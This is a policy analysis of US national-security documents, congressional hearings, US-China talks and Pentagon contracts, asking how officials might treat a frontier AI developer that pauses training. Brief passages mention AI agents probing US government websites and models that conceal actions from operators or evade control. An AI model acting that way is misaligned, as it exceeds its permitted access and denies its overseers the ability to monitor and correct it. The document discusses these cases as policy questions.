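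A forecast of frontier AI could naturally consider what happens if a leading developer stops, though Congress did not ask for that. The committee may also have too little capacity to do much. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) noted in *The NDAA* that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and that it might meet only three or four times before reporting. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the law did not require an announcement.

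Section 1533 deals with models the Pentagon already uses. A new team must write a standard method for assessing their performance, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. A model released in early 2026 that the Pentagon put into service within 30 days could therefore be nearly two years old before it was assessed this way. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that the definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include some of the most powerful and sensitive systems.

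In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it, and to weigh the cost of "slowing down" AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Congress thus accepted that some delay might be worthwhile. But that delay would come from government-required protections against tampering and insider threats, so the section offers at best modest support for a pause that a company chooses.

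The defence acts also cover human control of weapons. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can judge the situation, deploy a weapon and let it operate by itself, without a person approving each shot. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive, and to give its reasons. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

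Congress was considering firmer rules for 2027. The House bill would require the Pentagon to keep procedures for identifying the human commander responsible for starting, supervising and ending an autonomous use of force. The Senate bill would write a more detailed weapons policy into law. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). These provisions could restrain the armed forces considerably, but they would not protect a developer that refused to build the next model.

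### How the texts compare with the 2024 memorandum

| Document | Main reason for speed | Safety testing | Nearest passage to a company's decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Losing the lead would harm security, safety and rights | Voluntary government tests before release | Developers get advice on fixes before deployment |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The largest AI ecosystem sets world standards | Evaluations with developers; no next step after a bad result | Open release is up to the developer |
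| Defence act, December 2025 | Rivals may be pursuing advanced AI | Assessment of the Pentagon's major systems by 2028 | Officials weigh the cost of "slowing down" against security |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Faster adoption wins wars | One of the areas to clear of "blockers" | Suppliers may not limit lawful military uses |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Keeping a technical advantage over adversaries | Agencies test the systems they use | Suppliers may not disable systems in use |

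The case for speed changed less than the tone. Biden had also feared falling behind, but he made trustworthy AI a condition of staying ahead. The Action Plan treated trustworthiness as a quality that AI products need, and Hegseth was willing to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. An official applying Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, could have argued that a pause served its purpose, but it would be much harder to argue that a pause served the purpose of Hegseth's strategy.

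Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasted Biden's voluntary tests at a civilian standards body with Trump's approach, in which security agencies do their own testing and write assurance requirements into contracts. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he described the new standard as "severable the moment it goes wrong". The government could cut off a faulty system, but a supplier could not do so without government approval. The other contributor, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, saw more continuity than change between Biden's and Trump's memorandums.

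None of the five texts discusses a company choosing to stop training. Officials may not have minded if one did. The Action Plan gives some support for this, because its advisers wanted the private sector to lead and objected mainly to government interference. A company that is free to build what it likes can presumably also choose not to build it. But the same advisers thought America had to have the most powerful systems, and they may have assumed that companies would want to build them.

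More likely, nobody expected a pause. Officials tend to write rules about conflicts they have already had. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, NSPM-11 banned suppliers from disabling military systems, and Nguyen and Horowitz both connected the two. OpenAI disclosed its first training pause in August 2026, after all five texts were written. The steering committee's January 2027 report, if it appears, will be a better test because the committee's members will know that a leading developer has stopped training twice. If they also ignore the possibility of a pause, indifference will become a more plausible explanation.

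The omission is also less significant in some documents than in others. Hegseth was instructing his own staff on how to use AI, so he had little reason to discuss how companies train it. The Action Plan covers the whole industry, down to apprenticeships for electricians, so its omission is more surprising, though it still leaves officials free to respond as they choose.

### Priorities, budgets and conduct

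Strategy documents are most reliable as a guide to what an administration will fund, and these clearly put faster adoption first. Hegseth could draw on money from Trump's 2025 budget law and from a special reserve for speeding up AI projects. He also warned that military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could have their funding reviewed. Congress gave no money to its committee on the most advanced AI, and the research on reliable and controllable AI that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 depended on Congress providing the funds.

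The two documents are much less useful for predicting what officials will do when a model alarms them. A reader of the Action Plan in July 2025 would have expected the administration to keep out of developers' release decisions. Within a year, it had taken two steps that the plan did not recommend. The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

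## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

Officials commented on pauses before writing any of those strategy documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Defence officials who responded publicly rejected the idea, mostly arguing that China would carry on.

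### What officials said before any company paused

General Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, spoke to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 30 March 2023. He called the American advantage over China in AI "tenuous" and warned that it would weaken if the leading companies halted development, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. His view deserves more weight than most because the NSA now decides which models are dangerous enough to need special testing. But he left the agency in early 2024, and his successors may not share his view.

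The fullest discussion took place on 19 April 2023 in the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, official transcript, 2023). Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the letter and said he thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He then asked three witnesses whether other countries would consider stopping, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and the others did not.

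Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former Biden White House official, replied that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange, and doubted that the United States would know how to use the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage the country had given up. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the military cybersecurity company Shift5, thought a pause was unworkable and feared that it would "enfeeble" American industry.

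None of the three held government office at the time, and two worked for companies that sell technology to the armed forces. They were open to some limits. Matheny wanted a licensing system for large models, and Sankar said he would welcome regulation.

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the argument most bluntly. At a military technology conference in Baltimore on 3 May 2023, he said, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop" (DefenseScoop, 2023). On 24 May he told an intelligence conference in St. Louis that neither the public nor the private sector should pause, because doing so would risk ceding supremacy in AI to China or Russia (C4ISRNET, 2023). Sherman was responsible for the Pentagon's computer systems and had no authority over AI developers. In Baltimore he presented his opposition to a pause as a personal view.

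Biden's senior advisers, including Jake Sullivan, argued for a large lead without saying much about pauses. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Schneider refers to a "Sullivan doctrine" of keeping "as large a lead as possible". He adds that the administration did not apply the most extreme version of this doctrine to chip exports, because officials also weighed other considerations when setting the limits. Having compromised on chips, the administration might also have compromised on a pause.

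At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He was arguing against regulation and did not address a pause. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview held in Rome that May and published on 21 May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese-controlled AI.

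Vance was the most senior of these speakers and the least certain. He was also the only one whose questioner described an AI system getting out of control. The others were responding to a proposed six-month, industry-wide moratorium, whose supporters feared future systems more than any particular model. Those speakers' answers are weaker evidence of how they would have treated a single company that stopped for two weeks after finding a fault.

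### The argument in steps

No official set out the whole argument, but their remarks combine into one:

1. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would not.
2. The American lead is short, so a pause would use up much of it.
3. The country with the better AI will have the stronger armed forces.
4. An American pause would therefore make the United States less secure.

Sherman supplied the first premise and Nakasone the second. Rounds supplied the third by predicting that AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition".

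The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the pause would do more harm than good. Sankar's question about the last day of the moratorium was meant to show this. The question is a good objection to a fixed-length pause with no plan, because the country could end the six months with the same models and the same worries. A company that stops to repair a particular fault has a better answer, but only if it can say what it is repairing and when it will be ready to resume.

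### Would China carry on?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who formerly ran HTC's business in China, rejects the first premise, that China would not slow down if America did. He called that belief "complete BS" in his conversation with Lindsay, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Douthat in *China Doesn't Worry About A.I. Like We Do* that it is hard to call the competition a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI.

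Chan's point weakens the idea that China will match every American move, but it gives Chinese laboratories no reason to stop. A company that is behind has an incentive to continue while the leader pauses. Chinese developers also compete with one another, so one that stopped out of caution could lose customers at home.

Chinese leaders have been more willing than American ones to endorse AI safety in international settings. China signed the Paris summit's declaration, which called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", while the United States did not (Fortune, 2025). But the declaration did not oblige anyone to slow down, so signing it is weak evidence that China would do so. Xi Jinping's later appeals for cooperation are also weak evidence, because a country that is behind benefits if the leading country accepts limits.

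The first premise is therefore probably true of a pause by American companies alone. How fast the Chinese companies would advance in the meantime depends partly on how much they learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. A developer that relies on distillation needs the leader to keep releasing better models, so an American pause would slow it down a little.

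### How much of the lead a pause would cost

Estimates of the US lead differ by more than a year. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Paul Scharre of CNAS used a figure of 18 to 24 months in 2024. Such estimates generally rely on models that outsiders can test, so they miss unreleased models on either side. That omission matters more now that the US government sometimes asks companies to hold models back.

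Evidence on chips suggests a longer US lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier, and Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had taken further steps to restrict Chinese access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

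Bessent was defending his government's chip policy and had reason to sound confident. But if he was roughly right, Chinese developers would struggle to exploit an American pause, because they could not easily get the computing power to speed up suddenly. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. In that case, the American advantage in chips could shrink over several years.

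If every American developer stopped completely while Chinese developers continued at the speed at which both sides had been moving, the American lead would shrink by one month for each month of the pause.

| American lead before the pause | After two weeks | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's smallest gap) | 3.5 months | China leads by 2 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 6.5 months | 1 month |
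| 14 months (Epoch AI's largest gap) | 13.5 months | 8 months |
| 18 months (Scharre's lower figure) | 17.5 months | 12 months |

If the US lead is seven months, a two-week pause would use up about 7% of it and a six-month pause about 86%. Nakasone's warning was therefore reasonable as a response to the letter, but it applies poorly to a two-week pause, which would shorten the lead by less than the uncertainty in any estimate of it.

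Real pauses would usually cause less delay than the table implies. A company that stops half of its work for two weeks loses about one week of progress. OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was also partial, stopping only some of its training. When one company stops while its American rivals continue, the national lead shrinks only if that company was ahead of them, and only until one of them overtakes it. The officials in 2023 were worried about the country's position, so their argument has little force against a pause by a single laboratory in second place.

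A pause could shorten the US lead by more than the table shows. A company may take weeks to get a large training run going again, and staff who leave during a long pause may not return. Progress may also be speeding up, in which case a month of delay means losing more capability than it did in 2023. Even if a two-week pause shortened the lead by three times the figure in the table, a seven-month lead would still be more than five months long.

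Repeated pauses are a better reason for concern. A company that stopped for two weeks every quarter would lose eight weeks a year, and a seven-month lead would disappear in less than four years if nobody else made up the difference. An official who accepted one pause might therefore object to a series of them.

### What the lead is worth to the armed forces

The third premise was weak in 2023. Rounds illustrated it with the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. He said loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) had chosen what to attack in that war without a human order. All three witnesses agreed that such weapons were already in use. But those weapons predated GPT-4 by more than two years, and stopping work on large language models would not have delayed them.

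Sankar's testimony also showed that the best models were then contributing little to American defence. He complained that nobody could use a leading language model on the government's secret or top-secret networks. The armed forces were unable to run these models, so they could hardly have lost much from a six-month delay to the next ones. Sankar concluded that the Pentagon should adopt AI much faster, and described Ukrainian forces doing in days what took years in the United States.

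The premise is stronger in 2026 because the Pentagon now has agreements to use leading models on classified networks and wants new models within weeks of their release. Hacking has changed even more. Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A few months can matter to network defenders if a better model finds software weaknesses that an older one misses.

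A pause's effect on cybersecurity depends partly on who can use the model. Defenders need time to repair the weaknesses a model finds, and until they finish, an attacker can exploit any one that remains. Pausing the training of the next model would still leave the current one available for defensive work. A pause would seriously harm security if a Chinese developer released a much stronger hacking model in the meantime, but would do little harm if it only delayed the next American model.

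Some officials valued the lead for reasons largely unrelated to weapons. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told Chivvis, of the Carnegie Endowment, that he worried about Chinese models spreading the Communist Party's values around the world. Sankar made a similar point at the Senate hearing, noting that China required generative models to display "socialist characteristics". Such influence depends on which models people in other countries adopt. China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations in July 2026, according to Asia Times, and competition for adoption lasts for years. Two weeks of missed training at one laboratory would barely affect that competition, but a long absence of new American products could.

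### When the model itself is the danger

Matheny gave the best reply to this argument at the same hearing. Asked what kept him awake at night, he named new cyber and biological weapons for which the country had no reliable defence. He thought their makers would most likely use models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories had to "get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), RAND's published excerpt of his testimony, includes the same passage.

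He replies that if Chinese agents can steal the newest model, each American advance may soon become a Chinese one as well, and training faster does not widen the gap. The risk of theft is real. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. Ding took designs and software rather than a finished model, so the case shows that an employee could remove valuable work, but not that China has obtained a frontier model.

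Matheny's reply can be tested with the earlier numbers, assuming a seven-month lead that theft of the newest model would erase. A two-week pause would give up about 7% of that lead. If the company used the time to improve security, and lowered the chance of theft by more than seven percentage points, the country would keep more of its lead on average. A six-month pause would have to lower the chance by about 86 points, which is possible only if theft was nearly certain to begin with. Matheny's reasoning supports a short pause for a specific repair much better than it supports the moratorium that Rounds had asked him about.

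Opponents of a pause can answer that it contributes nothing if security staff can make the same repairs while training continues. Stopping training also does not protect existing models. And stealing a model would not give the thief the chips and engineers needed to build the next one, so the United States would begin to regain its lead after the theft.

That answer is less convincing when the developer fears the model itself. A company cannot always study a dangerous behaviour while continuing the training that may be strengthening it. The agents whose conduct led OpenAI to halt training in September 2026 had probed US government websites, so security officials could not treat the incident as a purely commercial problem. A model that attacks the wrong target or conceals its actions from its operators could harm the armed forces that depend on it, even if China never catches up.

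Officials have a response here too. Hegseth had already judged that moving slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Some would add that an American pause cannot make a Chinese model safe. If China trains an uncontrollable system while American laboratories are idle, the United States still suffers the accident, with weaker tools for dealing with it.

The disagreement therefore depends on how likely a particular model is to cause serious harm, and how much of that risk a pause would remove. None of the 2023 speakers estimated either. A developer with test results showing that its model evades control would offer evidence that none of them had, while a developer with only a general unease would probably get Sherman's answer.

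### An objection to slowing alone

Rounds left open the possibility of a joint pause. In March 2023, weeks before the hearing, he told Fox News (*Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*) that the United States should not stop "unless China, the Communist Party in China, is prepared to show evidence" that it would do the same. Vance's worry in Rome was also about a pause that China did not join. If both countries slowed equally, the gap between them would not change, and neither man's objection would apply.

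An official who accepts this reasoning should ask whether China would agree to a joint limit and whether anyone could verify its compliance. Matheny thought verification would be harder than agreement. A laboratory can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre, and he told the senators that AI lacks the signs that intelligence agencies usually use to distinguish harmless from harmful activity.

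Yet some of his recommendations would have made checking easier. He wanted companies to report large computing clusters and training runs to the government, and he wanted more intelligence collection on AI work in rival countries. He also proposed research on controls inside AI chips that could prevent anyone from training a large model without security safeguards, an idea he called a "moonshot". If it worked, two governments that distrusted each other might be able to enforce a limit, provided that both accepted the controls and neither could build enough chips without them.

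Trust matters less for a short joint pause than for a permanent limit. Under the assumptions above, the American lead would shrink by half a month at most if China cheated for two weeks, but China could overtake if it cheated for a year. The two countries could therefore start with small steps, though their governments would still have to discuss the pace of development.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

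Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. It quoted Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing its lead, the opposite of what Bessent would say about chips four months later.

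Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. On 26 September each government published its account of what they had agreed. Both accounts described a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

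The US and Chinese accounts give the dialogue different names. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and both leaders had agreed to use that term in place of artificial intelligence. The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason to be careful with either government's report of what the other accepted.

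The White House also did not define an incident. Stan noted that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Such a system might cover a model that escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, but it might not cover a laboratory that found something alarming in a test and stopped before anything happened. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift into "global governance".

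The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, described China's one-page statement as "light on details" and the summit as short of a breakthrough. Analysts still thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked that the two countries address its security risks together. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Disputes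 over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He did not say what counted as major. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

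| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | Whether it can produce commitments |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | What counts as an incident |
| Military decisions | Bessent: humans always involved | Xi wants AI under human control | A joint text and a way to check it |
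| Pace of development | Trump opposes global rules that constrain AI | Xi wants cooperation on safety | Whether either side has proposed a limit |

The military understanding covers how armies use AI, so both countries could comply with it fully while training new models as fast as they liked. Bessent made the same point when he said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to stay ahead. AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions neither the incident channel nor the exchange due that month.

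Neither China's September list nor the White House's description of the dialogue mentions the pace of training. An American company that paused in late 2026 could not cite a Chinese promise to do the same, which is the evidence Rounds asked for in 2023. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

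## What defence agreements with frontier AI companies require

No defence agreement whose wording is public requires an AI company to keep developing new models. Officials who feared that a pause would help China could have included such a requirement to guard against one. Companies have agreed to give the Pentagon access to models, engineers and advice, and the Pentagon can stop buying with little difficulty. But the government has withheld much of the agreements' wording, including descriptions of some of what it is paying for.

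### The agreements so far

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. OpenAI had started work a month earlier, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon signed further agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks.

| Company | Date | Ceiling | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
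| OpenAI | June 2025 | $200 million | Prototype agreement | AI for combat and administration |
| Anthropic, Google, xAI | July 2025 | $200 million each | Prototype agreements | AI for national security missions |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $3.5 million | Prototype agreement with Cyber Command | "AI platform training" |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | Not disclosed | Amended agreement | Use on classified networks |
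| Google, xAI | Early 2026 | Not disclosed | Follow-up agreements | Use on classified networks |
| SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Announced 1 May 2026 | Not disclosed | Deployment agreements | "Lawful operational use" on classified networks |

The Pentagon may spend up to a contract's ceiling but has not promised to. It committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI when the 2025 agreement began, or 1% of the $200 million ceiling, and HigherGov's total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, called the $3.5 million Cyber Command deal the company's largest public payout from the federal government. Classified spending could be higher, but on the public figures, cancelling the 2025 agreement would have cost OpenAI very little.

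### How a prototype agreement works

The 2025 awards are "other transaction agreements", which Congress lets the Pentagon use to develop prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon and each company negotiate terms that those rules would otherwise set, such as who owns the results and how either side can end the agreement.

The Pentagon pays for an initial piece of work and adds more later. In many government contracts, it adds work through task orders, each with its own price and deadline. In the 2025 awards, it amended the agreements to add deliverables, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). If the companies competed for the original award and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can legally give the developer a production contract without a new competition. A supplier that paused could miss that larger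 contract even if it had not breached its existing agreement.

Either side may also be able to end the agreement early. Federal agencies can normally end an ordinary contract for their own convenience, even if the supplier is not at fault, and prototype agreements commonly include a similar right. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could terminate if the government violated the terms, but it did not claim a right to terminate over doubts about its own model.

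OpenAI also said there that it had not sought classified work sooner because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". The Pentagon still signed with the company once it was willing. OpenAI thus held back on safety grounds without losing the customer, though it delayed a deployment and not the training of a model. The Pentagon could also wait easily because it already had Anthropic's models on its classified networks.

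### How little of the text is public

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the four 2025 awards and later amendments, but only one document, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks. The government blacked out the descriptions of the deliverables it had added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A promise to deliver a particular future model would most likely appear in those descriptions. The government also removed the entire "System Oversight" section from OpenAI's February amendment.

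Much less is known about the May 2026 agreements. Officials did not disclose their value or timing, or which models would run first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Poulson found that viewing the official record of even the small Cyber Command deal required a government login.

The Pentagon and OpenAI have also disputed which text they signed. One version of OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse military users' requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a government lawyer confirmed this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it was an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when the company objected. If OpenAI's account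 is right, officials wanted a more compliant model but accepted the company's refusal to promise one.

### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually sell access under a usage policy that forbids some legal activities as well as illegal ones. An "any lawful use" term stops a supplier from restricting the Pentagon's lawful uses. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, tension with AI developers over the scope of use began to emerge in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His 180-day deadline for adding the term to every AI contract fell on 8 July.

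The four companies were negotiating amendments to their 2025 agreements when they received the demand. Anthropic refused to deploy on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes", with some restrictions. The published clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

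A company can accept this term and still stop training its next model. The term would matter more if a company found its deployed model unsafe for one task, such as recommending targets, and wanted to block only that task. If the term were unqualified, the Pentagon could insist on using the model for that task as long as the task was legal. OpenAI would have a stronger position than a supplier that had accepted the unqualified term, because it kept "full discretion over our safety stack", the software that checks requests to its models and their responses. The model runs in the cloud under OpenAI's safeguards, and cleared OpenAI staff work alongside its military users.

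Civilian buyers wanted similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, proposed a clause allowing use for "any lawful Government purpose". According to *AI for Government* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the draft would also have stopped suppliers from refusing to produce answers because of their own discretionary policies.

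### Training, supplying and giving notice

A supplier that promises to keep a service running has to maintain an existing product, and users notice at once if the service fails. Promising to develop a successor is much riskier, because the research may not succeed. A careful company would probably make that promise only for a specified deliverable with a price and a date.

| Text | Must the company keep training? | Must it supply its newest model? | Must it give notice before stopping? |
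|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype agreements | No duty in the published parts | Access to its best models | Briefings on future models and their risks |
| OpenAI's published clauses, February and March 2026 | No | No | No |
| Pentagon announcement, May 2026 | No | Suppliers help deploy their "capabilities" | No |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | No | Access to a successor before the old model goes | Up to 30 days of overlapping access |

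The 2025 agreements come closest to requiring companies to supply their newest model. The Intercept reported that all four companies agreed to provide access to their best large language models. A company that stopped training would still meet this commitment by continuing to offer its best existing model. The requirement is less clear when a company has finished a model but is holding it back because it failed a safety test. Officials could argue that the unreleased model is the company's best, and whether they were right would depend on definitions that remain secret.

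The Pentagon also hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. That could mean adapting an existing model to military work without training a new one. A company could continue this work if it paused only its next general model, but not if it paused all training.

None of the published terms requires a company to announce a pause. The 2025 agreements did, however, call for companies to give briefings on future trends and hold exercises in forecasting risk. The stated aim was to help the Pentagon understand the dangers of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models" and "avoid strategic surprise". A company that had halted training over a safety problem would find it hard to leave that out of a briefing.

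This passage is also the most favourable to a company that pauses. Pentagon officials acknowledged in a contract that the next models might be dangerous, and they arranged for the developers to warn them so that they could reduce the risks. The published wording leaves open whether stopping would count as reducing them. Officials might also doubt the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that benefited the companies. An official who agreed with her would want proof before accepting a supplier's reason for a pause.

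GSA's March draft clause had the most definite rule about withdrawing a model. Before replacing or discontinuing a model, a supplier would have had to give the government access to both that model and its successor for 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. A training pause would not have triggered the rule, because the old model would have stayed in place. But a company that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, with no successor ready, could not have complied. GSA issued its final clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), so the March draft is evidence of what buyers wanted rather than of suppliers' current obligations.

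The Pentagon affirmed in March 2026 that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the Pentagon's agreement with the company and would need a new agreement to do so. If the NSA has not signed one since, it would lose less as a customer than the rest of the Pentagon if OpenAI paused training.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements with developers involve no purchase. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. CAISI and the companies also agreed to work together on ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

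When a company pauses, CAISI has fewer models to test, but it hasn't paid for a product it won't receive. It has no order to cancel or production contract to withhold. Its staff don't need the next model for operations, so they can judge a company's alarm with less at stake than a military customer. A developer could use the same testing arrangement to show them the unreleased model that worried it.

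Because these agreements depend on consent, CAISI loses its access if a company stops cooperating. Officials can also put pressure on a company to consent, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In that case officials used voluntary testing to slow a release. They would find it hard to use the same agreements to speed up training, because the right to examine a model doesn't let them require a company to build one.

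### A six-month freeze

If a supplier with a 2025 prototype agreement and a model on the classified networks stopped training its next model for six months, the deployed model would keep running and the engineers who support it would stay at work.

The Pentagon would have no complaint about the existing service as long as the company maintained it. Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, maintenance includes updating the software that checks for forbidden uses. The Pentagon would still have access to the best model the company offers. The Pentagon would have its clearest claim if one of the redacted deliverables named the next model and gave a delivery date. It could then refuse to pay for that item, agree to a later date or end the agreement. Extensions are not unusual. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, was due to end in mid-2026 and now runs to June 2027.

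None of those remedies would restart the training run. American courts seldom order a company to do research it has promised and usually award money instead.

The Pentagon's stronger response would be commercial. It could leave the rest of the $200 million unspent and give the next award to a rival, as Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models encourages. Under that rule, classified users would also notice a pause almost as soon as the public did. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft once took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud. With that delay, classified users would not have felt a six-month freeze until well after it had ended.

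Changing suppliers takes time as well. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. This was about seven months after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though officials had fast-tracked the move. If another migration took as long, the paused supplier would have resumed training before its replacement was fully in place, so an official who wanted the best model soonest might do better to wait for that supplier than to switch.

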